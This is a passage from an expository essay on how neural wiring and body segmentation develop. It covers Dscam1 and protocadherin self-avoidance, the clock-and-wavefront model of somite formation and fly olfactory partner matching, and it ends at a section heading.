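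*Independent guidance of retinal axons in the developing visual system of Drosophila* describes flies in which some photoreceptors lack a gene called *glass* and send their axons astray. It reports that normal axons in these flies still reach the proper height in the lamina, although their neighbours have gone elsewhere. This is the hardest result to explain if axons keep their places only by holding on to each other, because one would then expect the errors to spread.

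Hein, Suzuki and Grunwald Kadow (2013), in *Gogo Receptor Contributes to Retinotopic Map Formation*, found something closer to a mixture. They removed the receptor Golden goal (Gogo) from photoreceptor groups of different sizes. Large groups of axons without it ended up irregularly spaced, and many then chose the wrong cartridges, apparently because the map beneath them was disordered. This fits the scaffolding rule. Small groups without the receptor fitted into the map perfectly, presumably because the normal axons around them kept them in place.

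These results are compatible with the simulation by Kehribar and colleagues, which shows that timing and adhesion can produce the map without target signals. A fly could still use such signals to orient the whole map, while adhesion keeps neighbours together. In that case, removing either the signals or the adhesion might do less damage than expected, because the other would partly compensate.

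## How nerve cells avoid their own branches

In the fly's lamina, a growing front stops when it overlaps with enough other fronts, whichever cells they belong to. In many neurons elsewhere, two branches of the same cell turn away from each other when they meet, but they can cross or run alongside branches of other cells. Biologists call this self-avoidance.

The agent here is a growing branch, and its rule is to retreat when it touches a branch of its own cell but keep growing when it touches a branch of another cell. Retreating spreads a neuron's branches evenly over its territory, with few gaps or crossings. Growing past the branches of other cells lets many neurons cover the same territory. If branches retreated from other cells as well, each neuron would end up with a patch to itself, an arrangement known as tiling.

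### Predictions without molecules

Biologists proposed this rule long before they knew of any molecule that carries it out. Kramer and Kuwada (1983), in *Formation of the receptive fields of leech mechanosensory neurons during embryonic development*, followed neurons that sense touch on a leech's skin. Each neuron sends out several axons, and each axon grows into its own area of skin, so the neuron's field consists of adjoining areas that do not overlap.

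Fixed signals in the skin could produce the same patchwork by marking where each axon has to stop. But if the axons keep one another out, removing one should let its sister axons spread into the area it left, which should stay empty if fixed signals set the boundaries. Biologists later surgically prevented or delayed the growth of some branches in leech embryos, and the results matched the predictions of self-avoidance.

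The rule also predicts that a neuron grown alone in a dish will spread its branches evenly, since it needs no neighbours to do so. Where neurons of the same type overlap freely, their branches cannot be recognising a label for the cell type, because both neurons would carry it. Each neuron must have some mark that its neighbours lack. An observer could work this out from pictures of whole cells, but could not tell from them whether the mark is a surface molecule or, say, electrical activity that all branches of a cell share. The pictures also could not show how many neurons can have marks before two have the same one.

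### Thousands of variants in the fly

In flies, the mark is a set of variants of the surface protein Dscam1. Its gene contains 12 versions of one segment of the protein's outer part, 48 of a second and 33 of a third. The cell uses one version of each segment in each protein molecule, so it can make 12 × 48 × 33 = 19,008 different outer parts. Each neuron makes only 10 to 50 of them, according to *How clustered protocadherin binding specificity is tuned for neuronal self-/nonself-recognition*, and its selection is largely random.

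Two Dscam1 molecules on touching membranes bind if all three segments match, but hardly bind if one segment differs. Binding then makes the membranes repel each other. All branches of a neuron carry the same few variants, so they repel one another, but a branch of another neuron usually carries different ones.

In 2009, Hattori, Chen and colleagues tested this account in *Robust discrimination between self and non-self neurites requires thousands of Dscam1 isoforms*, using flies that could make only 12, 24, 576, 1,152, 4,752 or 14,256 variants. They looked first at sensory neurons in the larval body wall. A neuron's dendrites crossed and bundled together without any Dscam1, but avoided each other normally with as few as 12 variants.

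The second part of the rule depended more on the number of variants. With 12 or 24 variants, the dendrites of two types of neurons, which normally overlap, avoided each other almost completely. The overlap increased with the number of variants, and at 4,752 it was the same as in normal flies. Reducing the variety therefore turned self-avoidance into something close to tiling, although each Dscam1 molecule worked as before.

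The results were similar in the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain with about 2,500 neurons. Most of their axons split into two branches, which grow apart and form two lobes. Flies with 576 variants formed only one lobe, those with 1,152 did somewhat better, and those with 4,752 were normal. The lobe was probably missing because branches of different neurons repelled each other as if they were sisters, since a neuron with only one variant separates its own branches well if the neurons around it are normal. The shape of the damaged brain alone would not have revealed this, because the sister branches had not separated, which looks like a failure of self-avoidance.

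### The chance of a shared variant

Suppose that two neurons each draw *k* different variants at random from a pool of *N*. Any variant in the second neuron has a chance of *k*/*N* of also being in the first, so the two share *k*²/*N* variants on average. The chance that they share at least one is

P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*k*²/*N*)

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *N*. The approximation gives these values, which are up to two percentage points too low for the smallest pool.

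| Variants in the pool (*N*) | *k* = 10 | *k* = 30 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 16% | 79% | 99% |
| 1,152 | 8% | 54% | 89% |
| 4,752 | 2% | 17% | 41% |
| 19,008 | 0.5% | 5% | 12% |

Hattori and colleagues give a risk of 4.4% when each cell has 30 variants from a pool of 20,000, which agrees with the formula. Doubling the number of variants in each cell raises the risk as much as cutting the pool to a quarter. The risk depends only on the number of variants per cell and the size of the pool, so a fly needs many variants but could use an entirely different set of the same size.

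A small risk for each pair adds up when there are many pairs. Ten neurons form 45 pairs, and at 4.4% each, the chance that no pair shares a variant is only about 13%. Hattori and colleagues calculated that if a single shared variant triggered repulsion, a pool of 20,000 variants could not reliably keep even three neurons distinct, so neurons must tolerate some sharing.

A large pool is much more useful if neurons can share a few variants without repelling each other. Suppose each neuron has 30 variants and repulsion requires at least four shared ones. Two neurons then repel each other by mistake about 6% of the time with a pool of 576 variants, 0.6% with 1,152 and 0.003% with 4,752. Going from 1,152 to 4,752 reduces the chance of sharing four or more variants to about 1/200 of what it was, compared with about a third for the chance of sharing any. This fits the flies, which still had clear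 defects with 1,152 variants and none with 4,752.

However, nobody measured the cut-off of four. Hattori and colleagues likewise assumed limits of about 10% and 20% sharing in their model. The calculation also assumes that every variant is equally likely, but real neurons produce some more often than others, which makes sharing more common. The amount of protein matters too, since flies with two copies of a 576-variant gene had less overlap between neurons than flies with one copy, although the pool of variants was the same size. *The modern expansion of Dscam1 isoform diversity in Drosophila* (2025) cites a more recent estimate that 2,000 variants are enough. The general argument holds despite such revisions, but finding the threshold requires measurements of the molecules.

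### From address code to self-recognition

The gene Dscam1 can make thousands of surface proteins, which act as tags identifying the neuron that carries them rather than its partners. Such a gene had seemed to be what a molecular code for connections would need. *Brain wiring with composite instructions* (Hiesinger, 2020) recounts that researchers were especially interested in such genes as possible sources of identification tags, and tended to think of these tags as instructions for wiring.

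The address code had some experimental support. A 2006 study examined sensory neurons on the fly's back whose axons branch in an elaborate pattern. It compared two strains that could each make 11,088 variants, but not the same set. The branching patterns differed, and the researchers proposed that particular variants control the formation of particular branches. This was a reasonable inference, since the number of variants could not explain the difference.

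Hattori and colleagues re-examined the same neurons, scoring the branches without knowing the strain and correcting for the large number of comparisons. A few branches still seemed to differ between strains, but the differences disappeared in flies with the same deletions but a different genetic background. Two of their strains, one with 4,752 variants and the other with 14,256, had no variant in common and together covered all 19,008. Any variant that an address might have required was missing from one of these strains, yet the branches were normal in both.

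Randomness is another problem for the address code. Hassan and Hiesinger point out that nobody can predict which variants an individual neuron will express. They compare the variants to the random codes of garage door openers, which only have to differ from the neighbours' codes. But an address has to be the same in every animal, or at least match something in the target, and two cells that each express a random set of variants would match only by chance.

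The evidence is strong for the neurons that Hattori and colleagues tested, but it may not apply to every neuron. A later study, *A systematic CRISPR screen reveals redundant and specific roles* (2023), reports that Dscam1 diversity has specific as well as redundant roles, so the number of variants may not be the only thing that matters.

### Fifty-eight genes in the mouse

Vertebrates have Dscam proteins too, but not in thousands of variants. Their neurons use another family of surface proteins, the clustered protocadherins. The mouse has 58 genes for these proteins, in three groups: alpha (14), beta (22) and gamma (22). A fly neuron randomly selects its variants when it edits the message copied from a single gene. According to *γ-Protocadherin structural diversity and functional implications*, vertebrate neurons instead randomly choose promoters, the stretches of DNA where copying starts.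 The two protein families have unrelated sequences, but in both, matching variants bind to each other.

In *Protocadherins Mediate Dendritic Self-Avoidance in the Mammalian Nervous System*, Lefebvre, Kostadinov and colleagues (2012) studied starburst amacrine cells, retinal neurons whose dendrites spread out in a flat disc. A cell's dendrites rarely cross each other, but they freely cross those of neighbouring starburst cells and form synapses with them. When the team deleted all 22 gamma-protocadherin genes in the retina, crossings within a cell became several times as common. Cell size and the number of branch tips did not change.

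Losing the gamma genes also kills many other neurons, so the tangled dendrites might have been a side effect of missing neighbours. To test this, Lefebvre and colleagues also deleted a gene that these neurons need in order to die. The neurons survived, but the starburst dendrites were still tangled. When grown in isolation, normal starburst cells also formed evenly spaced branches, as the rule predicts, but cells without the gamma genes did not.

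The team then gave every cell in the retina the same single gamma variant. Either of the two variants they tried restored self-avoidance, but neighbouring cells overlapped less than usual. To measure this, the researchers filled pairs of neighbours with different dyes and compared their overlap before and after flipping the image of one cell. Normal cells overlapped more before the flip. With a single variant, the overlap before the flip was 1.01 or 1.08 times the overlap after it, depending on the variant.

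Lefebvre and colleagues interpret this as neighbours avoiding each other. But we would also expect a ratio near 1 if the cells had no effect on each other. The fly neurons with 12 variants, by contrast, kept almost entirely apart. The change still disrupted the circuit. Kostadinov and Sanes (2015), in *Protocadherin-dependent dendritic self-avoidance regulates neural connectivity and circuit function*, found that starburst cells form synapses with themselves when self-avoidance fails, and do not connect with other starburst cells when they cannot tell those cells from themselves.

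Fifty-eight variants would be far too few if mouse neurons used them as fly neurons use Dscam1. Suppose each mouse neuron draws 15 of the 58. Two neurons will share about four on average, and the chance that they share at least one is over 99%, but the chance that they draw the same 15 is about one in 30 trillion. Mouse neurons could therefore remain distinct if repulsion required nearly the whole set to match.

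The leading explanation is that protocadherins pair up side by side in one membrane, and that these pairs link with pairs on the opposite membrane to form a chain. The chain grows as long as each variant has a match on the other side, but an unmatched variant can end it. Only two membranes with nearly the same set of variants can build chains long enough to cause repulsion. The mouse thus needs only a few variants, because its neurons recognise combinations and tolerate far more sharing of variants between cells.

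The single-variant experiment is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because Lefebvre and colleagues replaced only the gamma genes. Neighbouring cells could still have differed in their alpha and beta variants, which should have ended the chains. *Clustered Protocadherins Emerge as Novel Susceptibility Loci for Mental Disorders* reports that alpha and gamma proteins act together in starburst self-avoidance, so the alpha proteins are relevant here. Perhaps the added gamma variant was so abundant that it outweighed the others. Remaining differences between the cells might also explain why their overlap fell only to the level expected by chance.

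Kostadinov and Sanes told reviewers that it remains unproven that each starburst cell selects a few variants at random, although there is convincing evidence that Purkinje cells do. Kostadinov had detected gamma variants in groups of about ten starburst cells but could not get consistent results from single cells.

### One rule or several

Self-avoidance is a case of multiple realizability only if different animals follow the same rule. "Retreat from your own branches" describes what they do only loosely. Young starburst cells grow too many branches, which often touch, and lose most of the crossing ones by the twelfth day after birth. In the worm *C. elegans*, dendrites instead touch briefly and then both pull back, according to *Dendrite morphogenesis in Caenorhabditis elegans*.

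*The kpc-1 3′UTR facilitates dendritic transport and translation efficiency of mRNAs* notes that the worm has no Dscam gene. Its PVD neurons, which detect harsh touch, use a protein called netrin instead. A receptor on the tip of one dendrite captures netrin and presents it to a different receptor on another dendrite, which causes repulsion without any individual mark. In mutants with extra PVD neurons along the body, the dendrites of different neurons also avoid each other and divide up the territory, which pictures of a single PVD neuron would not have shown. The worm's neurons therefore follow the first part of the rule but not the second, at least towards cells of their own type.

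The effect of removing a molecule also differs between species. In worms without working netrin signals, about 70% of the dendrites studied still avoid each other, according to *Actin assembly and non-muscle myosin activity drive dendrite retraction*, apparently because at least one other pathway does the same job. Mouse Purkinje cells also use a second signalling system alongside protocadherins, and some fly sensory neurons still partly avoid themselves without Dscam. We would not expect such partial defects from the rule alone.

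The same molecular mechanism can also carry out different rules. Millard and Zipursky (2008) report in *Dscam-mediated Repulsion Controls Tiling and Self-avoidance* that flies use Dscam1 for self-avoidance and a related protein, Dscam2, for tiling, while the mouse protein DSCAM seems to serve both. In each case, branches carrying matching proteins repel each other. Whether this repulsion leads to self-avoidance or tiling depends largely on whether neighbouring cells carry the same variants of the protein.

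Starburst cells do not appear to need any particular protocadherin variant to avoid their own branches, but particular variants can matter for other functions. Lefebvre and colleagues studied mice without three of the gamma variants, C3 to C5. As many neurons died in their retinas as in retinas without any gamma genes, but their starburst cells avoided their own branches normally. Zipursky, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Astrocyte morphogenesis requires self-recognition*, found that one of the three, C3, helps to shape astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell.

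Self-avoidance may not explain all of the fly's variants either. If 2,000 or 5,000 are enough to keep neurons distinct, self-avoidance leaves most of the 19,008 unexplained. Water fleas make about 3,000 variants and honey bees about 6,000. Dscam1 also works in the insect immune system, and *The modern expansion of Dscam1 isoform diversity in Drosophila* links the extra variety to immunity and to the flies' overall fitness.

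## How an embryo sets the length of its body segments

The cells that form a backbone seem to follow a rule about time, whereas a nerve branch that avoids its sister branches responds to what it touches. Early in a vertebrate's development, blocks of tissue called somites form in pairs on either side of the future spinal cord, one pair after another from head to tail. They later give rise to the vertebrae, the ribs and the muscles attached to them. A stretch of unsegmented tissue, the presomitic mesoderm, lies behind the newest pair. Cells enter it from the tailbud, at the rear end of the embryo, and leave at its front end when they join a somite. *The vertebrate Embryo Clock* reports that a new pair forms every 30 minutes in zebrafish, 90 minutes in chicks, two to three hours in mice and four to five hours in humans.

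Embryos of one species form a nearly constant number of somites even though they vary in size, so a smaller embryo has to make shorter somites. Cooke and Zeeman (1976), in *A clock and wavefront model*, pointed out that most models of the time could not explain this. According to *Timing by rhythms*, the puzzle came from frog embryos that kept their proportions after an experimenter made them smaller.

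### One segment per cycle

In Cooke and Zeeman's model, every cell in the presomitic mesoderm has an internal oscillator, the clock, and these clocks are synchronized. A front of sudden change, the wavefront, moves through the tissue from head to tail. Each cell is an agent whose rule is to keep cycling until the wavefront arrives, then stop its clock and act according to the point it has reached in the cycle. The cells that the wavefront passes during one cycle become one segment.

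The model did not identify any molecules or explain how the frozen pattern turns into separate blocks of tissue. According to *Patterning with clocks and genetic cascades*, experimental evidence for a clock came more than 20 years later, when biologists found a gene in chick embryos that switches on and off rhythmically.

If the front moves at speed *v* and the clock has period *T*, each segment has length

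*S* = *vT*

and if segmentation lasts for a time *d*, the number of segments is

*n* = *d*/*T*

as *Recent advances in understanding vertebrate segmentation* puts it. The speed here is measured relative to the tissue, since the embryo is growing at the same time. The numbers below are invented to show how the formulas work.

| Illustrative embryo | Front speed | Clock period | Duration | Segment length | Complete segments |
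|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 µm/h | 0.5 h | 15 h | 50 µm | 30 |
| Clock 10% slower | 100 µm/h | 0.55 h | 15 h | 55 µm | 27 |
| Front half as fast | 50 µm/h | 0.5 h | 15 h | 25 µm | 30 |
| Everything half as fast | 50 µm/h | 1 h | 30 h | 50 µm | 30 |

Slowing only the clock gives fewer, longer segments in a body of the same length. Slowing only the front gives a body half as long with the usual number of segments, which is what the small frogs had. *Spatiotemporal control of pattern formation during somitogenesis* explains that Cooke and Zeeman had to assume the front's speed is proportional to the embryo's length to get this result. Nothing in the model accounts for that relationship.

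The formulas are true almost by definition. If exactly one segment forms in each cycle, *S* = *vT* follows from the definition of speed. But the claim that *v*, *T* and *d* are independent could be false. It implies that an embryo with a slower clock still has a front of normal speed and still stops making segments at the normal time.

Regular segments alone can't confirm the clock-and-wavefront model, because several rival models also produce them. *Spatiotemporal control of pattern formation during somitogenesis* lists three early rivals, based on the cell division cycle, on timing shifts between oscillating cells, and on chemicals that react and diffuse. Descriptions of the clock-and-wavefront model also vary. In the version that *Molecular and Mechanical Cues for Somite Periodicity* describes, the front advances in pulses because the clock keeps halting it. The same formula applies to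 both versions if *v* is the front's average speed.

In the original model, Cooke and Zeeman wrongly assumed that the whole presomitic mesoderm oscillates in step. *Delta-Notch signalling in segmentation* explains that only nearby cells do. Cells oscillate more slowly as they approach the front, so they lag behind the cells nearer the tail. As a result, stripes of gene activity sweep forward through the tissue and stop where the next somite will form. This hardly affects the formula, because as long as the stripe pattern is steady, one stripe reaches the front and one segment forms for each cycle in the tailbud.

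### Slowing the clock in zebrafish

Testing the model requires changing the clock without changing growth. Schröter and Oates (2010), in *Segment Number and Axial Identity in a Segmentation Clock Period Mutant*, did this with zebrafish in which a piece of viral DNA had disrupted the gene *hes6*. They filmed the mutant embryos next to their normal siblings and identified the mutants only after taking the measurements.

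In the trunk, the mutants took 6.5% (±1.2 percentage points) longer to form each pair of somites. Body length and the length of the presomitic mesoderm were the same as in normal siblings at every stage measured. The segmented part of the body therefore also grew at the normal rate, so the front moved at its normal speed. The total time the embryos spent forming somites did not change either.

With *v* and *d* unchanged, the formulas predict that segments should be 6.5% longer and about 6% fewer.

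| | Normal | *hes6* mutant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of somites 2 to 4 | | | 6–7% longer |
| Somites in live embryos | 33.4 | 29.7 | 11% fewer |
| Muscle segments two days after fertilisation | 31.6 | 29.2 | 8% fewer |
| Vertebrae in adults | 26.3 | 24.4 | 7% fewer |

The lengths match the prediction well. The number of somites falls, as predicted, but by somewhat more than 6%, especially in the live embryos. If segmentation lasted equally long in both groups, 11% fewer somites would mean an average period about 12% longer. The 6.5% figure comes from the trunk only, so the mutation may slow the clock more in the tail. Alternatively, the last somites may be hard to count on film.

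*Topology and Dynamics of the Zebrafish Segmentation Clock Core Circuit* reports that losing only one of the two copies of *hes6* also slows segmentation and reduces the number of segments by an amount consistent with the longer period. The first result is therefore less likely to have been a side effect of a badly damaged embryo.

Schröter and Oates also used the mutants to test a proposed addition to the model, that the number of clock cycles determines which part of the body a cell belongs to. If it did, the anus should form at the same segment number in every fish. It lay level with segment 17.5 on average in normal embryos and segment 16.1 in the mutants, 55% of the way along the row of segments in both. In the mutants, the fins and the edge of activity of one *hox* gene (a family that gives body regions their character) also lined up with lower segment numbers. Something other than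 the segment clock therefore determines what each region of the body becomes.

An attempt to slow the clock in mice shows how much the result of such an experiment depends on molecular details. *Hes7 3′UTR is required for somite segmentation function* describes three strains with altered versions of *Hes7*, a central gene of the mouse clock. A simulation had predicted that each strain would have a longer clock period and so fewer vertebrae, and that the strain with the largest change would have the fewest. But all three had malformed vertebrae and ribs along the whole spine, much like mice with no *Hes7*, and the number of vertebrae did not differ between strains. The title suggests that the cause was a part of the gene's messenger RNA that does not code for protein. Since the alterations seem to have broken the clock, the mice are not evidence against *S* = *vT*.

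The rule is also better supported for somites than for the backbone, which forms later. *Segmentation of the zebrafish axial skeleton relies on notochord sheath cells* concludes from work with zebrafish lacking two or three clock genes that the skeleton along the body's axis does not need the clock to divide into segments. It relies on cells around the notochord, a rod that runs along the embryo's back. But the number of vertebrae fell along with the number of somites in the *hes6* mutants, so some signal between the tissues may normally match the two patterns.

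### Which genes oscillate

In 2011, biologists compared the genes that switch on and off with the clock in mice, chicks and zebrafish. They cut out the rear half of the presomitic mesoderm on one side of each embryo and measured the activity of thousands of its genes. They stained the rest of the embryo for a gene already known to oscillate, and the position of the stripe showed how far through its cycle the embryo had been. They could then put the samples in order and reconstruct a full cycle from embryos that had each given one measurement.

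Mice, chicks and zebrafish each have an estimated 40 to 100 oscillating genes. Most belong to three signalling systems, Notch, FGF and Wnt, which cells throughout the body use to influence one another. But the genes that oscillate within each system mostly differ between species. Of the 56 mouse genes most reliably identified as oscillating, only *Hes1* and *Hes5* had counterparts that oscillated in both chicks and zebrafish.

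Some of this difference must be measurement error. When the team analysed the same mouse samples twice, the two runs gave 322 and 764 candidate genes, with only 64 in common. The mouse lists also missed *Lfng*, which other researchers had already seen oscillating in mice. But another method confirmed several of the differences. *Axin2*, a gene of the Wnt system, oscillated in both mice and chicks, while *Dact1* did so only in mice and *T* only in chicks.

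*Hes1*, *Hes5*, *Hes7* and the related *her* genes of zebrafish encode proteins that switch genes off, often including their own. Such a self-silencing gene may be the central part of the clock in all vertebrates. If so, the clock is a weaker case of multiple realizability than self-avoidance, where flies and mice use unrelated proteins, because evolution has replaced many of the clock's surrounding parts but kept the central one. Insects offer a better example. Some also add segments one by one as they grow, and *Patterning with clocks and genetic cascades* reports that the oscillating genes in the beetle *Tribolium* include *eve* and *odd*, which are not among the oscillating genes that vertebrates share.

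The molecular differences are large enough that a recent review, *RNA–Protein Dynamics of the Segmentation Clock and Its Implications in Developmental Disorders* (2026), keeps the evidence from each species separate. The formula does not depend on these differences, since it works for any clock that has a period.

### Why the human clock is slower

But the formula takes the period as given, so it cannot explain why a human embryo needs about twice as long as a mouse embryo to form a somite. In *Species-specific oscillation periods of human and mouse segmentation clocks*, Matsuda, Hayashi and colleagues (2019) turned mouse and human stem cells into cells like those of the presomitic mesoderm and grew both in a dish under similar conditions. The gene *HES7* oscillated with a period of two to three hours in the mouse cells and five to six hours in the human cells. The difference therefore does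 not require an embryo, with its particular size, shape and food supply.

One possible cause was the *HES7* gene itself, which differs between the two species. Matsuda and colleagues swapped the gene between the mouse and human genomes. If its sequence determined the period, mouse cells with the human gene should have slowed to roughly the human period. But the swap did not change the periods dramatically, so the main cause had to be elsewhere in the cell.

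They then measured the steps of the cycle. When *HES7* is active, the cell copies it into RNA, cuts out stretches called introns that do not code for protein, and uses the rest to make HES7 protein. The protein shuts down the gene, so production stops. Once the existing protein breaks down, the gene becomes active again. A delay at any of these steps makes the cycle longer.

In human cells, the protein broke down more slowly and the delays before its production were longer. When the team put the measured rates into a mathematical model of the loop, the model oscillated with a period of about 150 minutes for mice and 300 minutes for humans, according to preLights' *species specific oscillation periods of human and mouse segmentation clocks are*, a commentary on the work. The gene swap makes this explanation more convincing than a good fit alone would, because it ruled out the most obvious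 alternative.

*A stem cell zoo uncovers intracellular scaling of developmental tempo across mammals* extended the measurements to more species. The researchers made cells produce HES7 protein, used a drug to stop production, and timed how long half of the protein took to disappear. The table lists these half-lives beside the approximate periods from *Metabolic activities are selective modulators for individual segmentation clock processes* (2025).

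| Species | Clock period | Half-life of HES7 protein |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | 2–3 h | 24 min |
| Rhinoceros | 4 h | 32 min |
| Cattle | 4 h | 33 min |
| Marmoset | 6 h | 46 min |

In each species, the clock's period is between five and eight times the protein's half-life. All the cells were making the human version of the protein, so the differences in half-life must come from the cells rather than the protein, which agrees with the result of the gene swap. The marmoset, a small monkey, has a slower clock than the rhinoceros, so body size does not explain the differences in clock speed.

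Nobody knows why the reactions run at different speeds. Matsuda and colleagues published their results in *Science* in 2020, and in a press release from ASHBi, a research institute in Kyoto, a team member called the difference between the cells a "key remaining" mystery. Metabolism is an obvious possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. *Metabolic regulation of species-specific developmental rates* compared mouse and human cells and found that metabolic rate per unit of mass scales with the speed of development. With only two species, however, almost anything slower in human cells will appear to scale with the clock. *The stem cell zoo for comparative studies of developmental tempo*, which covers up to seven species, reports that the speeds of the HES7 reactions do not scale with metabolic rate.

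Metabolism can still affect the clock, since interfering with the chain of reactions that supplies much of a cell's energy can change the clock's period in a dish. That does not show that evolution changed the period in the same way. *Metabolic activities are selective modulators* points out that from one species to another, protein breakdown and the removal of introns slow down, and the delay in production lengthens, all in proportion. A single master control could produce that pattern, but so could natural selection acting on each step separately. Miki Ebisuya, the senior researcher on the gene-swap study, and her team blocked different metabolic processes in mouse and human cells and concluded that no single principle sets the tempo, according to *The rhythm of life*, a news report from PRBB, a research park in Barcelona.

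The last row of the table of illustrative embryos shows why the speed of the biochemistry has so little effect on the anatomy. If the clock, the front and the growth of the body all run at half speed, the segments have the same length and number as before. Matsuda and colleagues found slower reactions for several other genes and in another type of cell, and much of human development may therefore be slow in this way. By contrast, the *hes6* mutation slowed only the clock, and the fish had fewer vertebrae.

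### A timer in each cell

Biologists have usually explained the front with signals that spread through the tissue. FGF and Wnt proteins are most concentrated near the tailbud and fade towards the head, and a cell would stop oscillating where the signal becomes too weak. On this view, a cell removed from the embryo has no gradient around it, so it should have no cue for when to stop oscillating.

In *Cell-autonomous timing drives the vertebrate segmentation clock's wave pattern* (2024), Rohde, Bercowsky-Rama and colleagues separated cells from the rear quarter of the zebrafish presomitic mesoderm and filmed each one alone in a dish without added signalling molecules. One fluorescent protein showed the clock and another marked the start of differentiation, when a cell takes on the character of part of a somite.

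The isolated cells oscillated, slowed down, then stopped and began to differentiate at about the same time. On average, 174 isolated cells went through 4.4 cycles, compared with 3.4 for 128 cells tracked inside embryos. In both groups, about 80% of cycles were longer than the one before. Cells from farther forward stopped sooner, as if their timer had started earlier. Cells from the tailbud stopped at about the same time as those that had just left it, so the timer seems to start when a cell leaves the tailbud or is taken out of it.

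To test whether the timing of differentiation depends on the number of clock cycles a cell has completed, Rohde and colleagues used embryos without two of the main clock genes, which disables the clock. Isolated cells from these embryos still began to differentiate after 305 minutes on average, compared with 281 minutes for normal cells, so the timer runs without the clock.

The formula survives this change if the front is simply the place where cells are stopping at a given moment. Suppose the tailbud lays down new tissue at a rate *g*, and each cell stops a time *D* after leaving it. The cell at position *x* leaves the tailbud at time *x*/*g* and stops at time *x*/*g* + *D*. At time *t*, the cells that are stopping are therefore at

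*x* = *g*(*t* − *D*)

This place moves towards the tail at speed *g*, although nothing travels through the tissue. Segment length is *gT*, which is the old formula with *v* = *g*. The length of the timer does not affect segment length, only how much unsegmented tissue lies between the front and the tailbud. This version may also remove the need for Cooke and Zeeman's extra assumption, because if a small embryo lays down tissue more slowly in proportion to its size, its front will be slower too.

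The timer does affect segment length if it differs from place to place. The speed of the front is then

*v* = *g* / (1 + *g* · d*D*/d*x*)

where d*D*/d*x* is how much the timer lengthens for each unit of distance towards the tail. With the normal illustrative embryo, a timer that lengthens by 0.1 hours every 50 micrometres slows the front from 100 to 83 micrometres an hour, and the segments shrink from 50 to about 42 micrometres.

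Something similar happens when an experimenter places a bead soaked in FGF beside the presomitic mesoderm. Up to seven unusually short somites form on the head side of the bead, then one unusually long one on the tail side, after which the somites line up again with those on the other side of the body. FGF would have this effect if it lengthened the timers of cells near the bead. The front would slow as it met cells with longer and longer timers, then speed up as the timers returned to normal. Adding FGF to isolated cells in the dish did lengthen the timer. The average number of cycles rose from 4.0 to 6.4, and the last peak came after 568 minutes instead of 269. These isolated cells provide better evidence for the timer than the bead experiment, which a gradient that directly marks the front's position would also explain.

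Rohde and colleagues note that the front in Cooke and Zeeman's 1976 model was a gradient of timing inside cells, so their own account is in some ways a return to that model. But the timers are imprecise, and the number of cycles varied more in the dish than in the embryo, where cells that joined the same somite differed by at most one cycle. Adding FGF did not make the isolated cells more regular. Other signals from the surrounding tissue probably keep the timing of neighbouring cells similar, since a clean boundary would otherwise be hard to form.

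The result may not hold for every vertebrate. Other researchers have kept isolated mouse and human cells oscillating in a dish without the gradual slowing that Rohde and colleagues saw. But they used different conditions, including drugs that block one of the cells' signalling pathways. Those conditions could have prevented the timer from running, or mammals could depend more on signals from outside the cell. Nobody has yet identified the molecules that make up the zebrafish timer, so researchers can't look for the same ones in mice.

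## Rewiring the fly's sense of smell with surface proteins

The length of a body segment depends on how fast the clock runs, not on which genes drive it, but the connections of a fly's smell neurons seem to depend much more on particular molecules. The fly has about 50 types of smell neuron, whose axons grow into a part of the brain called the antennal lobe. There, each type connects with one of 50 types of projection neuron, which carry the signals deeper into the brain. The axons and dendrites of a matching pair meet in a small ball of tissue called a glomerulus. Biologists give each glomerulus a short code name, such as DA1, and name both of its neuron types after it.

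If surface molecules determine which neurons connect, changing the molecules should change the connections predictably. Researchers in Liqun Luo's laboratory at Stanford University tested this in 2025, and their experiment is probably the best argument for studying the molecules as well as the rules.

### Sperry's chemical tags

Roger Sperry's chemoaffinity hypothesis, set out in a 1963 paper, was that neurons carry chemical "identification tags" and that an axon connects only with neurons to which it has a specific chemical attraction. Hiesinger compares this to a key and a lock, since no synapse should form where the key does not fit. Sperry thought that in many regions the tags might distinguish almost every neuron. In a molecular code where each protein is either present or absent, six proteins would be enough to label the fly's 50 types of smell neuron, since 2⁶ = 64.

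But a code made only of attractive proteins can't distinguish between some dendrites. Suppose an axon carries proteins 1 and 2, each of which sticks to the same protein on another cell. The axon will stick to a dendrite with proteins 1, 2 and 3 just as well as to one with only 1 and 2. If protein 3 repelled the axon, the axon would stick better to the dendrite without it.

Biologists have usually tested such codes by removing one protein at a time. In most cases only a few axons go astray, even when the protein is completely absent. This may be because other proteins do the same job, but we would also expect it if surface proteins played only a small part in the choice of partner. Redirecting a neuron to a new partner chosen in advance is a stronger test, because that result is much less likely to happen by accident.

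### A search along a line

In the first of the three studies, *Dimensionality reduction simplifies synaptic partner matching in an olfactory circuit*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how many candidates an axon has to choose from. They found that an axon searches along a narrow strip rather than through the whole three-dimensional lobe, where some glomeruli lie at the surface and others deep inside.

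The projection neurons spread their dendrites through the lobe first. The smell axons cross it between about 18 and 32 hours after the pupa forms, putting out side branches. Branches that touch the right dendrites survive, and the rest soon withdraw.

Lyu and colleagues bred flies in which they could see one type of neuron at a time throughout development. They examined 12 types of projection neuron, including four whose adult glomeruli lie inside the lobe. At 30 hours, all 12 had some dendrites at the surface. The dendrites of the four interior types were there before any smell axons arrived, so the axons could not have drawn them out. The team also examined six types of smell neuron. Their axons all stayed on the surface, and each type followed its own arc. In the pairs that the team labelled together, the projection neuron's dendrites lay across its partner's arc. Pairs that belong in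 the interior meet at the surface and sink later, apparently because neurites from neighbouring glomeruli push them inwards.

An axon therefore has to choose among a few types instead of 50. If "a few" means five, the choice takes about 2.3 bits of information instead of 5.6.

To test whether the path matters, the team rerouted axons by changing the amounts of Sema-2b and Toll-family proteins. The farther the axons strayed from their usual arc, the less they overlapped with their usual partners in adult flies. When most axons of one interior type, DC4, took the wrong path, some of their partners' dendrites were still at the surface in the adult.

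Changing these proteins could also have affected the choice of partner directly. Lyu and colleagues argue against this because all the axons of a type carried the change, but those that missed their partners were apparently the ones that had left the path. This is a good argument, although they compared groups of axons in different animals and did not follow single axons from start to finish. The concern is still plausible, because another study from the same laboratory found that one member of the Toll family does affect partner choice.

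### Three pairs of proteins that repel

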